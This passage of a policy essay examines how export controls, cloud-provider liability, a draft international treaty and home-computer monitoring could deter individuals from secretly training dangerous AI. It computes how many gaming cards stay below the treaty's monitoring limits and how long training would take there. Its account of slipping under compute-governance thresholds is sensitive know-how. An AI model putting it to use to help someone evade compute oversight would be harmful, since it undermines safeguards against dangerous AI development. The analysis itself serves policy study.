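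An AI attack would be much harder to trace to a chip supplier than a nuclear attack would be to trace to the plant that made the material, because a trained model normally carries no sign of which chips trained it. To hold a seller responsible, investigators would need the developer's machine, with its serial numbers, and a record of every sale from the factory to the developer. By the time they had the machine, they would usually have found the developer too.

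American export rules avoid this problem by punishing a seller for supplying the wrong customer, whether or not any harm follows. The Commerce Department's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued by its Bureau of Industry and Security, restates one such rule. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to export advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the receiving branch is in another country.

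Chinese companies could still rent chips in foreign data centres without importing any. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

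The rule measures computing in total processing performance, or TPP, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824. Computing counts as "significant" above a TPP of 12 million, or about 758 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among several buildings. The rule still applies if someone resells the chips or a data centre takes on such customers later. Data centres that already served them have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for many chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass the chips on.

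This may deter large exporters, which have a lot to lose, but it was not written for small developers. The ten data-centre chips that Byrnes expects researchers to use would come to about 1.3% of the threshold if they were H100s. An American who buys a graphics card in an American shop also isn't exporting anything.

Earlier export controls have also failed to prevent large-scale smuggling. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. Even the low figure would supply 10,000 small developers with ten chips each.

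### Cloud providers

A developer who rents chips leaves more evidence than one who buys them. The provider has the developer's account and payment details, and can observe how much power and network capacity the work uses. To hold the provider responsible for an attack, investigators would have to show that the AI came from its data centre and that the provider knew, or should have known, what the developer was doing.

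Current rules mostly concern who the customer is. Under a US rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026, applicants for certain chip export licences must show that the recipient screens its customers and keeps out unauthorised remote users. They must also list any remote users based in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and four other places, a list that would not include a home developer in Ohio or Portugal.

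A general penalty for careless providers could indirectly constrain the hobbyist with $100,000, but it would have to be very large. Suppose one customer in a million will use rented chips to cause a disaster, and the provider would certainly have to pay $10 million for it. The expected cost is $10 per customer, so the provider has no financial reason to spend more than that on checking each one. A penalty of $1 billion would justify spending up to $1,000 per customer, and a large cloud company could pay it, unlike the hobbyist.

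Levi's warning about missing nuclear material also applies here. A provider that discovers a dangerous training run can help the police stop it, but its lawyers may advise silence if reporting the run would expose the company to a ruinous penalty. A law could promise leniency to providers that report promptly and reserve the heaviest penalty for those that conceal what they know.

### Publishers of open-weight models

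Companies that publish open-weight models usually put their names on them, so investigators would only need to establish which model an attacker had used. The tests by Nikolić and colleagues could often identify the model if police recovered a working copy, even one the attacker had modified.

It would be harder to show that the publisher was to blame. The attacker may be one of 100,000 people who downloaded the model, and he might have carried out the same attack with a competitor's model. The threat of punishment also has to deter the publisher before the model is released. A company with a valuable business might well hold back a dangerous model for fear of liability, but someone without such a business could publish under a pseudonym, as Paras Jha did with Mirai.

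The United States has moved away from controlling model weights. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a January 2025 export rule covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the parameters private. That May, the government announced that it would not enforce the wider package containing the rule, and a November 2026 rule formally removed the category for model weights. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, so an American penalty would have limited effect on their publishers.

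### States that shelter developers

Some governments might refuse to prosecute a developer who worked on their territory. To hold such a government responsible, other countries would have to trace him to its territory and show that it knew about him. As with nuclear material, it would probably be easier to prove where he worked than to prove that the government knew.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty under which countries could act against such a government before any attack. Sanctions and visa bans would normally come first. As a last resort, a member could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb the site. It would have to say publicly what would make it stop, and stop once the danger was over. A host government could therefore avoid being attacked by closing the project itself.

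The threat makes sense for a data centre, which a government can find and close, but much less sense for one computer in a flat that it can't detect. Blaming the country anyway would give its officials a reason to hide the case if they later found it.

### Laws against training

All these measures act on people other than the developer. A law could also punish the developer for training a dangerous system, before it harmed anyone. That might deter even a hobbyist who was sure nothing would go wrong.

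Existing laws on AI developers mostly cover large companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers, a payments news service, these developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Someone who trains an AI at home and sells nothing has no revenue, so he would not have to report to New York even if his AI were more dangerous than any product on the market.

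The revenue threshold makes sense if only rich companies can build dangerous systems, which has been true so far. It spares students and start-ups a burden that would bring little benefit. But if Byrnes is right, revenue will stop being a useful guide to which developers are dangerous.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would limit training itself. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers used to train leading open models in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no permission.

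Since inspectors can't see a training run directly, the draft also limits hardware. Any group of chips with more than the capacity of 16 H100s, meaning a total processing performance (TPP) above 253,184 or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, would have to be in a declared facility. Inspectors could use cameras and power measurements or stay on site, and could have the chips switched off if they could not tell what the chips were being used for.

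If a country suspected a hidden site elsewhere, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The United States and China would both have to agree, and the host would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

The draft lets each country set its own criminal penalties, but requires them for banned research and says they must be strong enough to deter. Scher and colleagues cite the fines and prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent, and suggest that governments might treat deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Informants would get legal protection and, if necessary, asylum. The draft also gives honest researchers a secure way to report a forbidden discovery they make by accident.

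No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### Thirty-seven gaming cards

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues argue that few individuals own that much computing power. But someone could get close to the limit for much less money with gaming cards. By Nvidia's specifications, the GeForce RTX 5090, its top gaming card of 2025, has a TPP of about 6,700 and 32 gigabytes of memory, so someone could own 37 of them and stay below the limits on both. At the launch price of about $2,000 each, they would cost $74,000, though they would train a large model less efficiently than data-centre chips because they exchange data more slowly.

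The table uses the draft's assumption that chips run at half their maximum speed and scales its figures to the gaming card. Real training at home would probably take longer.

| Capacity in H100s | Equivalent gaming cards | Time for Byrnes's 2 × 10²² operations | Time to reach the ban at 10²⁴ | When authorities would have found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 23,600 | 34 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
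| 1,000 | 2,360 | 5.6 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 236 | 2.3 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 38 | 15 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 234 days | 32 years | Never |
| 0.42 | 1 | 18 months | 76 years | Never |

Byrnes's single card has less than 1/37 of the capacity the draft would leave unmonitored. His more practical set-up of ten data-centre chips would also be below the limit and could finish the run in just over three weeks. The run would be illegal without approval because it exceeds 10²² operations, but no inspector would be monitoring the hardware. Even a run fifteen times larger, equal to the rough estimate for a human lifetime, would take only about seven months on 16 H100s.

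Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 partly because a lower one would be harder to enforce. Intelligence agencies can probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, but finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Under the draft, governments would make a reasonable effort to monitor sales above the capacity of one H100, a threshold that would miss the purchase of a single gaming card.

The limit is much more useful if Byrnes's estimate is too low. If general AI needed 100 times as much computing as he thinks, training it on 16 H100s would take four years. Anyone who wanted to finish sooner would need a larger cluster, which would cost more, be easier to find, and probably involve more people who might talk. Most AI chips are in a few large facilities, so the authorities could bring most of the world's AI computing under supervision within days, even if it took two years to do the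 same for the smallest clusters.

Better algorithms would gradually weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a little over three years from now, one gaming card would do what takes 38 today. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computing by itself.

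For this reason the draft would also ban research into more efficient training, and could extend the ban to other approaches, including AI modelled on the brain. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would fail if a method that needed far less computing succeeded, and that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might develop one. If the ban kept researchers from discovering or publishing such a method, most would-be home developers would have no way to train a dangerous system.

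Enforcing the ban would mean watching people as well as chips. The draft suggests interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. That is feasible for the roughly 5,000 researchers Scher and colleagues count at the top AI companies, but they estimate that millions of people, perhaps tens of millions, have basic technical knowledge of AI. Byrnes also expects the decisive work to look like a curiosity at first, so officials might not recognise it as something to ban.

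Governments have tried to restrict knowledge before. American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. The United States also used arms export rules to restrict encryption until 1996. A ban on AI research would affect many more people than the nuclear rules do, and a method that fits in a few pages would be easy to leak.

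### What it would take to reach home computers

Police could punish secret training on a single card only if they found it. The hobbyist in the earlier example would give up if he faced a $1 million penalty and a chance of discovery above 1 in 500. Suppose 10,000 of the 100 million owners of suitable cards were secretly building general AI, and police searched owners' homes at random. To reach that chance of discovery, they would have to search 200,000 homes in the time one training run takes, and they would find about 20 builders. If the hobbyist regarded the penalty as a loss of only $50,000, they would have to search four million homes. The draft treaty, by comparison, allows 20 challenge inspections per country each year.

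Automatic monitoring would be cheaper than searches. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that advanced hardware tell its owner and an international agency how much computing it does. The agency could lower the legal limit as algorithms improved. The proposal is aimed at high-end hardware, but governments could in principle require the same of gaming cards. Existing cards have no such function, and Scher and colleagues point out that owners could refuse to install an update that added it. Even if a card reported months of heavy use, the authorities could not tell whether it was training an AI or rendering a film without knowing more about what people did on their own computers.

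In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom took this idea to an extreme by imagining a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officials to suspicious behaviour. He thought something like it might be the only protection if individuals could easily destroy civilisation, but he also recognised that a despotic government could use it to make its rule permanent.

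The main objection to monitoring home computers is that the system could be abused. A government able to see what every computer is doing could also find journalists' sources and political opponents, and a later government would inherit the system. Hackers or foreign spies might break into it. Nearly all the people monitored would be innocent, since even in the example only one card owner in 10,000 is building general AI. Some might give up lawful research because it looked suspicious.

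Supporters of strict controls answer that unrestricted AI development could also lead to tyranny. Scher and colleagues argue that whoever first controlled a superintelligence might gain unrivalled power, and that as things stand this could be a group of one to ten people. They propose limiting abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and supervision by several countries.

This is a reasonable defence of inspecting data centres, which few people own and which inspectors can enter without seeing anyone's private life. It is a much weaker defence of monitoring homes, and Scher and colleagues don't use it that way. They doubt that monitoring consumer computers is possible, and call it "certainly not morally desirable". They would rather stop research before home computers become dangerous. If that failed and the method spread, their draft would offer no way to find someone who trained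 on one card and told nobody.
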